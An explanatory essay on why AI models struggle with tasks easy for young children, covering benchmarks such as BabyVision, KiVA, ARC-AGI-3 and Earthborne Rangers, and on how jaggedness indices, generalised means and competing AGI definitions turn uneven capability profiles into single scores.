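The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models are very good at imitating what people have already written or drawn, but poor at discovering anything new. In one of their tasks, someone has to draw a circle without a compass. A teapot with a round base would work better than a ruler, even though rulers and compasses are often used together. Children usually chose the teapot, but models from 2023 did so less reliably.

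*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) illustrates the limits of current AI with three stories, one about a digital child. In Gopnik's view, children learn how the world works largely by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a model trained on finished texts and pictures never does.

To test this explanation, researchers could let one model choose its own actions and give a second model a recording of those actions and their results. Suppose both have to find out which blocks set off a machine. The first can try a block alone when the results so far are unclear, while the second sees only what the first one tried. If the first learns more, choosing its own actions helped. If they learn equally well, the benefit came from the information, which a company could supply as training data.

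KiVA, a test of visual analogies that Yiu and Gopnik published with colleagues in 2024, helps show at which step a model fails. The test-taker sees an everyday object before and after a change, then has to identify what changed, identify how it changed, and apply the same change to a new object. Models including GPT-4V and o1 usually identified what had changed but had much more trouble with the other two steps. Children aged three to five did better than the models at all three.

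A model that notices a change in number but can't apply "one more" to a new object has evidently seen something relevant. Poor vision may still contribute to the failure, since noticing that there are more objects takes less precision than counting them. The models tested with KiVA are now several generations old, so its lasting value is in testing each stage separately, from noticing a change to applying it to a new object.

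### Weak visual input

A model may reason well but misread the picture. The simplest test is to replace the picture with an accurate description and leave the problem unchanged. On the grid puzzles described earlier, o3 did far better with text than with images, so most of its trouble with the images came from misreading them. If the description doesn't help, poor vision is unlikely to be the main cause.

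Multimodal models typically have an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model that uses those numbers. When a model seems to have "weak vision", the encoder may be failing to capture the relevant detail, or the language model may be failing to use it.

*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) examined vision networks on their own by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. The networks contained information that could be used to solve mental rotation tasks, with more of it in their middle layers than in their final ones. So a multimodal model could fail at mental rotation even though its vision encoder had captured the shapes well enough. Researchers could check this by connecting the language model to the encoder's middle layers and retraining the connection. If the model's score rose, the information had been getting lost between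 those layers and the language model. But the classifiers were trained on the task, so their success doesn't mean that an ordinary multimodal model could use the same information without similar training.

### Too little of the right training data

Perhaps models are bad at some easy tasks simply because they have had little relevant practice. People rarely write down how to follow a tangled line with their eyes, and companies may not have seen much reason to teach models to do it. If lack of practice is the cause, a moderate amount of relevant training should remove the weakness. If a model gets plenty of varied practice and still does no better, this explanation is probably wrong.

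The shortage-of-practice explanation overlaps with the core-knowledge explanation, because Luo and colleagues also recommend more data. If the weakness comes from a shortage of practice, more data should improve the practised tasks, but if it comes from missing core knowledge, the gains should spread to more complex tasks.

Training a model on what a child sees is a stricter way to study the role of data. Xu and Cai's model, trained on video from children's head cameras, did worse on physics tests than Meta's V-JEPA, which had learned from ordinary videos, but it was also smaller and had processed far fewer clips. A cleaner comparison would use identical networks trained on equal hours of each kind of video, with the same number of passes through it. Even then, failure by the model trained on children's video wouldn't prove that infants start with built-in knowledge, because a camera doesn't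 record what the infant touches or tries to do.

### BabyVision as a test of the explanations

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) assembled 388 questions of 22 types, covering spotting fine differences, following lines, understanding three-dimensional space and recognising patterns. They started from about 100 example pictures based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar ones. Two experts had to agree on each answer.

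Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% against the adults' 94.1%. The table gives some of the results.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connecting items along winding lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
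| Counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Identifying the view from another direction | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 14.2% overall. About a third of the questions are multiple choice. If each of those had four options, guessing on them would give an overall score of about 9%.

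The comparison with children is much smaller. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 20 children at each of four ages: 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. With so few questions, the gap on the full test could be quite different. The children also came from a single school population and had only one 45-minute class period, so the three-year-olds' scores may reflect their patience more than their vision.

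Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck", a version of the weak-vision explanation. They think models translate pictures into something like language before reasoning about them, and lose whatever is hard to put into words. In one question, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each route in words and matched the newspaper to the right bin, but swapped the other two, apparently because it switched lines where two crossed.

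If words are the problem, letting models draw their answers should help, especially with mazes and tangled lines. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for models that edit images. The best of the three models they tested, Nano Banana Pro, averaged 18.3%. None of the three solved any of the maze or line-connecting questions, whereas Gemini had solved 30% of the mazes when answering in words.

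This is evidence against drawing alone removing the difficulty, but it is a poor test of the bottleneck. The image editors were different models. A maze answer also counted only if it followed the same route as the reference drawing, so a model could fail because it draws badly. A better test would have one model answer the same questions both ways.

The training experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 practice questions with duplicates removed, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, or about 51 correct answers to 69.

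| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fine differences | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Following lines | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Understanding three-dimensional space | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Recognising patterns | 15.0% | 20.9% |

Practice therefore helped in three of the four categories, as the training-data explanation predicts, but the model still scored far below people. Chen and colleagues suggest that its line following didn't improve because this kind of training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words. That fits their theory, but the practice questions were also easier than the test. The model already got 34.2% of them right before training, so it may not have had enough practice with tangled lines.

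Much higher scores have since appeared, credited to the companies' own tests: 76.3% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 80.2% for its Muse Spark Open and 82.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. They are less certain than the January results because the companies may have used different prompts, image sizes or tools. If the highest is right, it closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between Gemini and adults. Chen and colleagues thought progress would probably require new designs that preserve visual detail during reasoning. The new scores aren't enough to tell whether they were right, because the gains could have come from changes to the design, the training data or both.

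### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how efficiently AI learns new skills. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles require no language or specialised facts, only core knowledge such as objects and simple arithmetic, which children typically acquire before age four. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

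ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player knows which actions are available but has to experiment to find out what they do and how to win, so the test gives direct evidence of whether models can explore.

A game that requires only the concepts of a four-year-old can still be difficult for an adult. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person got one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person can complete them all. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 completed one of the hardest.

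Early AI scores were close to zero, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading at 0.50%, according to Research & Development World. ARC Prize later changed the scoring to compare players with the median person instead of the second-best, but this added only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain the later change in scores.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the result depended on the setup. In the standard setup, used for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup added OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

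| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the memory features at its lowest reasoning setting than without them at its highest. The model and the games were the same, so most of the remaining errors in the standard setup came from difficulty keeping track of what it had learned. The standard setup therefore imposes an auxiliary demand when it is used to test whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games. ARC Prize still thinks the standard result matters, because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setup. It now reports both scores.

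Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is a demanding comparison, because ARC Prize calculated each median only from people who had completed the level. In its notes, Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people even when they succeeded.

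These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI models can't learn by exploring, but they don't refute a narrower claim about open-ended discovery. ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a step change but doesn't claim the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

They also don't identify what OpenAI changed to produce the improvement. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so it could infer rules from examples but rarely discovered them by playing. Astra scored 95.0% and 99.9% on the same tests. OpenAI mentions the special setup only for Astra, so Astra's 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison with Sol's 7.8%, and that is still a very large gain.

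When a model fails, its written reasoning can provide clues. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The comparison can show that a model misread a picture or pursued the wrong goal, although the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the model's choice.

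### Learning from practice

Children get better at a game by playing it. The research group Epoch AI tested whether leading AI models do too in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026). The models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which players can complete up to 21 objectives. They had the rulebook and could keep notes, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs.

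The models made poor use of their practice. Players choose a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, yet the models tried few decks. This looks like the lack of exploration that Gopnik describes. But the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch gave them a strategy guide, so they also had trouble carrying out good advice, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch preferred the training-data explanation. It thought companies could probably improve performance with focused training but hadn't made it a priority.

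The original test couldn't show how much of a model's final score came from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure. Epoch takes a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs and subtracts its best score in a separate run with only two playthroughs and no time to learn. If a model completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it, practice added three.

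At the time of an outside audit in July, this difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The weakness had lasted about five months since it was first reported.

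The comparison "almost as much as humans" is approximate. Only 13 people completed the human study, and they came from the test creators' personal and professional networks. Epoch measured people's improvement from their first two playthroughs, which they knew wouldn't count, but told models in the two-playthrough run to score as high as possible immediately. Epoch acknowledges this could exaggerate how much people learned, although it saw no sign that they wasted their early games.

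Memory also affected scores here. When a model's history becomes too long, the system condenses it into a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the system did this sooner. That gain is nearly three objectives, as much as some later models gained from practice. Someone who tested GPT-5.5 only with later summarising might have blamed its poor play on weak strategy.

### Whether a closed gap means a new ability

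A model that catches up with people on a test may have memorised the questions or been trained on similar ones, or it may have acquired an ability that it can use elsewhere. Training for a test can produce such an ability. If a company trains a model on mazes and the model can then follow wires in a circuit diagram, its weakness has shrunk in a useful way. The higher score is misleading if the model can follow only lines drawn like those in the test.

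Fresh questions of the same types can detect memorisation, but the new ones may happen to be harder. People therefore need to take both sets:

D = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

Suppose a model scores 82% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while adults score 94% and 92%. The model drops 12 points and adults drop 2, so D is 10 points. Since the new questions were only slightly harder for people, much of the model's drop probably comes from having seen or trained for the old ones. The new questions might also be harder for models in a way that people don't notice, so it helps to test an older model whose training ended before either set came out.

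The number of new questions also matters. If a model scores about 80%, its scores on BabyVision's 388 questions and on 100 equally hard new ones could differ by about nine points by chance. With only 20 new questions, they could differ by 18 points.

A model that has practised thousands of mazes will also do well on a new maze, so new questions of the same type won't distinguish narrow practice from a broader ability. Telling them apart requires types of question that were absent from training. Chen and colleagues' practice questions covered all four of BabyVision's categories, so their experiment can't show whether learning in one category carries over to another. They could check by training a model on three categories and testing it on the fourth. Outside researchers can't control how a company trains its commercial model, but they can invent a new type of question after the model's release.

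ARC-AGI-3 did this for the earlier grid puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on those puzzles but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on one kind of puzzle did not guarantee a high score on the next. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 needs a similar check. ARC Prize measured it on games outside the public set, which makes memorisation less likely, but the games share a format that companies can practise. OpenAI says its changes to the setup did not specifically target the test, but that statement does not cover its training. New interactive tasks with a different format and less predictable rules would be more informative than another set of similar games.

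Changing one rule can also expose a narrow strategy. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page reports that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting a single overpowered card. This was legitimate, and the best human player had used the card too, but it bypassed much of the planning that Epoch wanted to measure. When Epoch banned the card, several other leading models scored about the same, so their results had not depended on it.

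## Computing a profile and reducing it to one number

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on a difficult mathematics contest but solved 41% of a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 42% on the contest and 64% on the puzzles. Because the two tests aren't equally hard for people, the 47-point gap doesn't measure how uneven the model's abilities are. To build a profile, a tester first has to put every score on a common scale based on human performance.

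### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way of doing this in January 2026. Their unit is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. C is a limit that stops one superhuman score from dominating the profile. With C at 3, a model that is 10 standard deviations above the human average counts as 3 above it. Plotting z′ for every task gives the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those values across N tasks:

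J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ − average z′)² )

The index runs from 0 to C. It is 0 if the model is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task, so a model that does very badly at everything can also get 0. Readers therefore need the average z′ as well.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models. AIME 2025 is an invitation-only American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is the first of the grid-puzzle tests described earlier.

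| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z′ | Gemini 3 Pro | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z′ | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values of z′. It fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved far more on the puzzles than in mathematics. The example illustrates the method, but two tasks can't establish a trend, and the index might have risen with another pair. Leading models also soon stopped being weak at the puzzles. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is 1.15 standard deviations above the human average in the table.

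The result depends heavily on the baseline and the limit. The mathematics average comes from contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle average comes from a broader group of people. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, its score there would almost certainly reach the limit of 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01. With the original baseline, lowering the limit to 2 would leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's index at 1.50 but cut Gemini 3 Pro's to 0.76. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to a human percentile, such as the 99th, to make it less arbitrary.

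Even a model with perfect marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above average in the contest and only 1.57 on the puzzles. It could lower its index only by getting some mathematics problems wrong. Measurement error also raises the index. If a model were exactly level with people on ten tasks, but each z′ had a random error of about 0.5, its index would typically be nearly 0.5 instead of 0.

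### Why children's tasks break the scale

Nearly all adults pass tasks designed for young children, so their scores bunch together near 100%. The little variation between them may come mostly from slips of attention. Suppose adults average 98% on a 50-question test of object permanence, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A model that scores 92% has missed only three more questions than the average adult, but its z′ is −3, the lowest possible value. A model that scores 60% also gets −3, so z′ doesn't distinguish a small gap from a large one.

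Chance makes this worse. If a model gets 92% right in the long run, its score would typically vary by about 4 percentage points from one set of 50 questions to another, which is nearly two adult standard deviations.

Morris and colleagues mention an alternative based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's scores from the middle score. A few extreme scores have little effect on it. But if more than half of adults get full marks, it is zero and can't be divided by. The same problem arises with any test whose human score is given only as 100%. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) gives that figure for ARC-AGI-3. As described earlier, people often failed its public games, so individual results would give a usable spread.

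The table compares some remedies, using the same invented test. It assumes that four-year-olds average 60% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the questions are equally hard.

| Scale | Model that scores 92% | Model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Adult standard deviations, with a limit of 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Four-year-olds' standard deviations | +1.3 | 0 |
| Percentile among adults | Below the 1st | Below the 1st |
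| Rasch scale, based on item difficulty | 1.4 units below the average adult | 3.5 units below the average adult |

Child norms separate the two models, but a tester can't use them for calculus, which four-year-olds can't attempt. If the tester used child norms for some tasks and adult norms for others, the bars wouldn't be comparable, and the index would mix differences between abilities with differences between baselines.

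Percentiles are useful because they always fall between 0 and 100. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms. On an easy task, though, this can make a model with a perfect score look poor. If 70% of adults get full marks, a model with full marks outperforms only 30% of them. Counting each tie as half a win would put the model at the 65th percentile, which is more sensible but still suggests that it did better than the typical adult, who also got full marks.

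Taking the difficulty of each item into account preserves more information than a success rate alone. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with a high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was. The researchers had two AI models rate about 19,500 questions from 0 to 5 on how much they demanded of each ability, then estimated the level of demand at which each system they tested began to fail.

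This avoids dividing by a tiny human standard deviation, but it doesn't fully make abilities comparable. Prunty and colleagues caution that level 4 in working memory isn't necessarily equivalent to level 4 in theory of mind, so the spread between a model's levels has no clear meaning. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to give the levels a common meaning in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* by tying them to the proportion of the world's population that would succeed. Their data come from sources such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, so covering tasks for infants would require new data. Their approach still looks like the best remedy for developmental tasks, as long as each ability also has items hard enough to challenge adults.

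### Splitting and merging abilities

A tester can change a model's index without changing any of its answers. Suppose the tester gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nine mathematics tests instead of one, and the model did equally well on all nine. Its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example. If the tester instead merged mathematics and visual puzzles into one ability called "reasoning", the profile would have only one bar and the index would be 0.

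Researchers have practical reasons for merging abilities. Prunty and colleagues started with 18, dropped two because the AI raters didn't agree on them, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others as well. If questions always test two abilities together, the results can't show which one a model lacks. But the merged profile can't show when a model is strong in one ability and weak in another within the same group, even if the two are quite different in principle.

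One safeguard is to take the list from psychology and fix it in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that this stops anyone from narrowing the list to a model's strengths after seeing the results. The list may still suit people better than machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a human list can help organise tests without showing that AI abilities group together in the same way.

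How well one number summarises models' scores also seems to change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the single combination of four test scores that captured the most variation between models. It captured 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. The samples are very small, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

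Even a high percentage wouldn't mean that the models are smooth. If every model were exactly 3 standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual puzzles, one number would capture all the differences between models, but each would still have a jaggedness index of 1.50.

### The scoring in "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its ten domains of ability on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

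| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Superhuman performance gets no extra credit because each domain is capped at 10 points, but strength in one domain can still make up for weakness in another. A system with zero in memory storage and full marks in everything else would score 90%, even though it couldn't learn anything lasting from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a form of amnesia, warn that the total could be misleading, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

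The abilities most familiar from child development research add little to the total score. Theory of mind and visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation, are each worth 2 points out of 100. A model could therefore fail every question about what other people believe and still score 98%. Judging whether a video is physically plausible is one of several tasks that share the 4 points for visual perception.

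The weights within a domain can change its score a lot. GPT-5 earned its 6 points for auditory processing from speech recognition and the quality of its voice, and got nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calculates that weighting the five skills equally would cut GPT-5's auditory score from 60% to 33%.

The scoring can also hide progress. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o. People average 88.9%. If points were given in proportion to the human average, GPT-5 would get about 1.6 of the 2 points for visual reasoning, but it received none.

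The choice of domains affects the total even more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the research behind the theory, including smell, touch, awareness of the body and two kinds of physical movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind. Adding those five domains, each scored at zero, would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 38%.

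No model newer than GPT-5 seems to have an official score. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with tools to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. Models have also improved on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Claude Fable 5 scored 162 ten months later, and newer models have scored higher. GPT-5's 57% is therefore too old to be an estimate of how close AI is to AGI now.

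### DeepMind's list of abilities

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also lists ten abilities but divides them differently. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. The table roughly matches these abilities to the domains in "A Definition of AGI".

| DeepMind's list | Nearest match in "A Definition of AGI" |
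|---|---|
| Perception | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generation | Writing, speaking and making images |
| Attention | No separate domain |
| Learning | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | General knowledge and all three memory domains |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | No separate domain, though avoiding hallucinations is related |
| Executive functions | Planning, worth 1 point within on-the-spot reasoning |
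| Problem solving | Mathematics, in part |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, worth 2 points within on-the-spot reasoning |

Weighting DeepMind's ten abilities equally would lower a model's score much more for misunderstanding other people and probably less for poor vision. Speed would no longer count, because DeepMind's researchers think it should be measured separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

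However, they want a percentile for each ability rather than an average. The percentiles would be based on a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the tests would be private so that models can't have seen them in training. They say a system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half of the sample, but this understates how demanding the standard is. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true proportion would be higher, but still well below half.

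The three profiles in DeepMind's paper are all hypothetical. The researchers think existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet fill in a whole profile reliably.

### Averages that penalise weak abilities

With the generalised mean, a tester can choose how far a high score makes up for a low one:

M = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵖ )^(1/p)

Here s is the score for each of n abilities, and the tester chooses p. At p = 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lowering p further gives weak abilities more influence, until only the weakest one counts.

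Suppose a model scores 95, 90, 85, 55 and 20 on five abilities, and a definition of AGI requires an overall score of 65.

| Method | Value of p | Overall score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 69 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 65.1 | Just |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60.3 | No |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 49.2 | No |
| Minimum | Towards −∞ | 20 | No |

Under the geometric mean, the model would pass if its weakest score rose from 20 to 30, but would still fail, with 64.3, if its three best scores all rose to 100. Merging or splitting abilities can also reverse these verdicts. Merging the two weakest abilities into one with a score of 37.5 would raise the geometric mean to 72.3, a clear pass. Splitting the weakest into two abilities that each score 20 would lower the ordinary average to 60.8, a fail.

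Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing just one. The result is 24% for GPT-5, based on an earlier total of 58%, and 7% for GPT-4. The invented model would get about 60%.

The low figure for GPT-5 depends on an arbitrary choice. The model scored zero on memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero as well. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gets a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one hundredth would give about 39%, even though no memory test could distinguish the two replacement values.

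Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But a score on one set of puzzles depends on how hard its designers made them, so there is no reason to expect it to match a percentage of general intelligence.

The same problem affects Fourati's second example, which combines 17 published tests without comparing the scores with human scores. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME 2025 and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder contest problems. The method treats the 1% as a severe weakness, although most people would probably solve none of those problems. A generalised mean can identify a weak ability only if the scores are already on a common scale based on human performance.

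Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses also depends on the task. Prunty and colleagues note that careful planning can compensate for a poor memory for future tasks, while excellent spatial reasoning can't make up for not knowing how to operate a car. They use the geometric mean by default, but weight each ability by its importance to a particular kind of work, based on a survey of 410 employees. With weights like these, poor vision would barely affect the score of a model that edits text but would greatly lower the score of one that inspects machinery.

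## Whether an uneven profile defeats a single threshold for general intelligence

In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AI systems with general intelligence already exist. Other experts thought AGI was still a decade or more away. Toner, who writes about AI policy, argued the same year that uneven abilities help explain this wide disagreement. A system with uneven abilities can meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another. If AI had progressed smoothly, as a child does from preschool to a doctorate, it might have met every definition at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered.

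### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This ties the term to consequences people care about. Todd takes it to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is a much harder test than an exam. But heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles give AGI less weight than the charter did.

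Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. A capable system may also go unused for legal or ethical reasons. They propose separating how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do, so that a superhuman chess program still counts as narrow. Their levels compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill:

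- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

A system reaches a level by performing at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. According to the paper's 2025 revision, no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level that best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts roughly this standard and points out that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

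The word "most" is imprecise. If it means more than half, a system could fail 49 tasks out of 100 completely and still qualify. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* also notes that the levels don't include a list of tasks or a number that separates narrow from general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they criticised the original scheme for making generality all or nothing and proposed five levels of breadth instead.

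Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The main advantage of their approach is that it checks for missing abilities that a system's strengths may hide. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a large amount of text each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They warn that rereading is inefficient and eventually fails on tasks that take days or weeks.

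"A Definition of AGI" averages scores across ten domains, so strengths can make up for weaknesses in a total such as GPT-5's 57%. But the paper sets the threshold for AGI at 100%, which requires full marks in all ten domains, so whether a system reaches it depends on its weakest domain.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because enough training can produce skill at almost any known task. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and takes such tasks as a sign that AGI has not arrived yet, however well a system performs on other tasks.

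| Definition | What it measures | Level required | Can strengths make up for weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than people at most of it | Yes, within the share that "most" leaves out |
| Competent AGI | Non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult on most of them | Yes, within the share that "most" leaves out |
| Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Full marks in every domain | Not at the 100% line, but yes in lower totals |
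| ARC Prize | Learning unfamiliar tasks | No tasks left that are easy for people but hard for AI | No |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only under a definition based on task performance. The claim fails under the levels, the ten domains and Chollet's approach, while the economic definition gives no clear answer without evidence that AI is replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the details are open to dispute, but the example shows how the same evidence can support opposite conclusions under different definitions.

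### The case that AGI is already here

In the *Nature* comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define general intelligence as breadth across domains combined with strong performance within them, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. They don't require perfection, because no person knows everything. They also don't require a body, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

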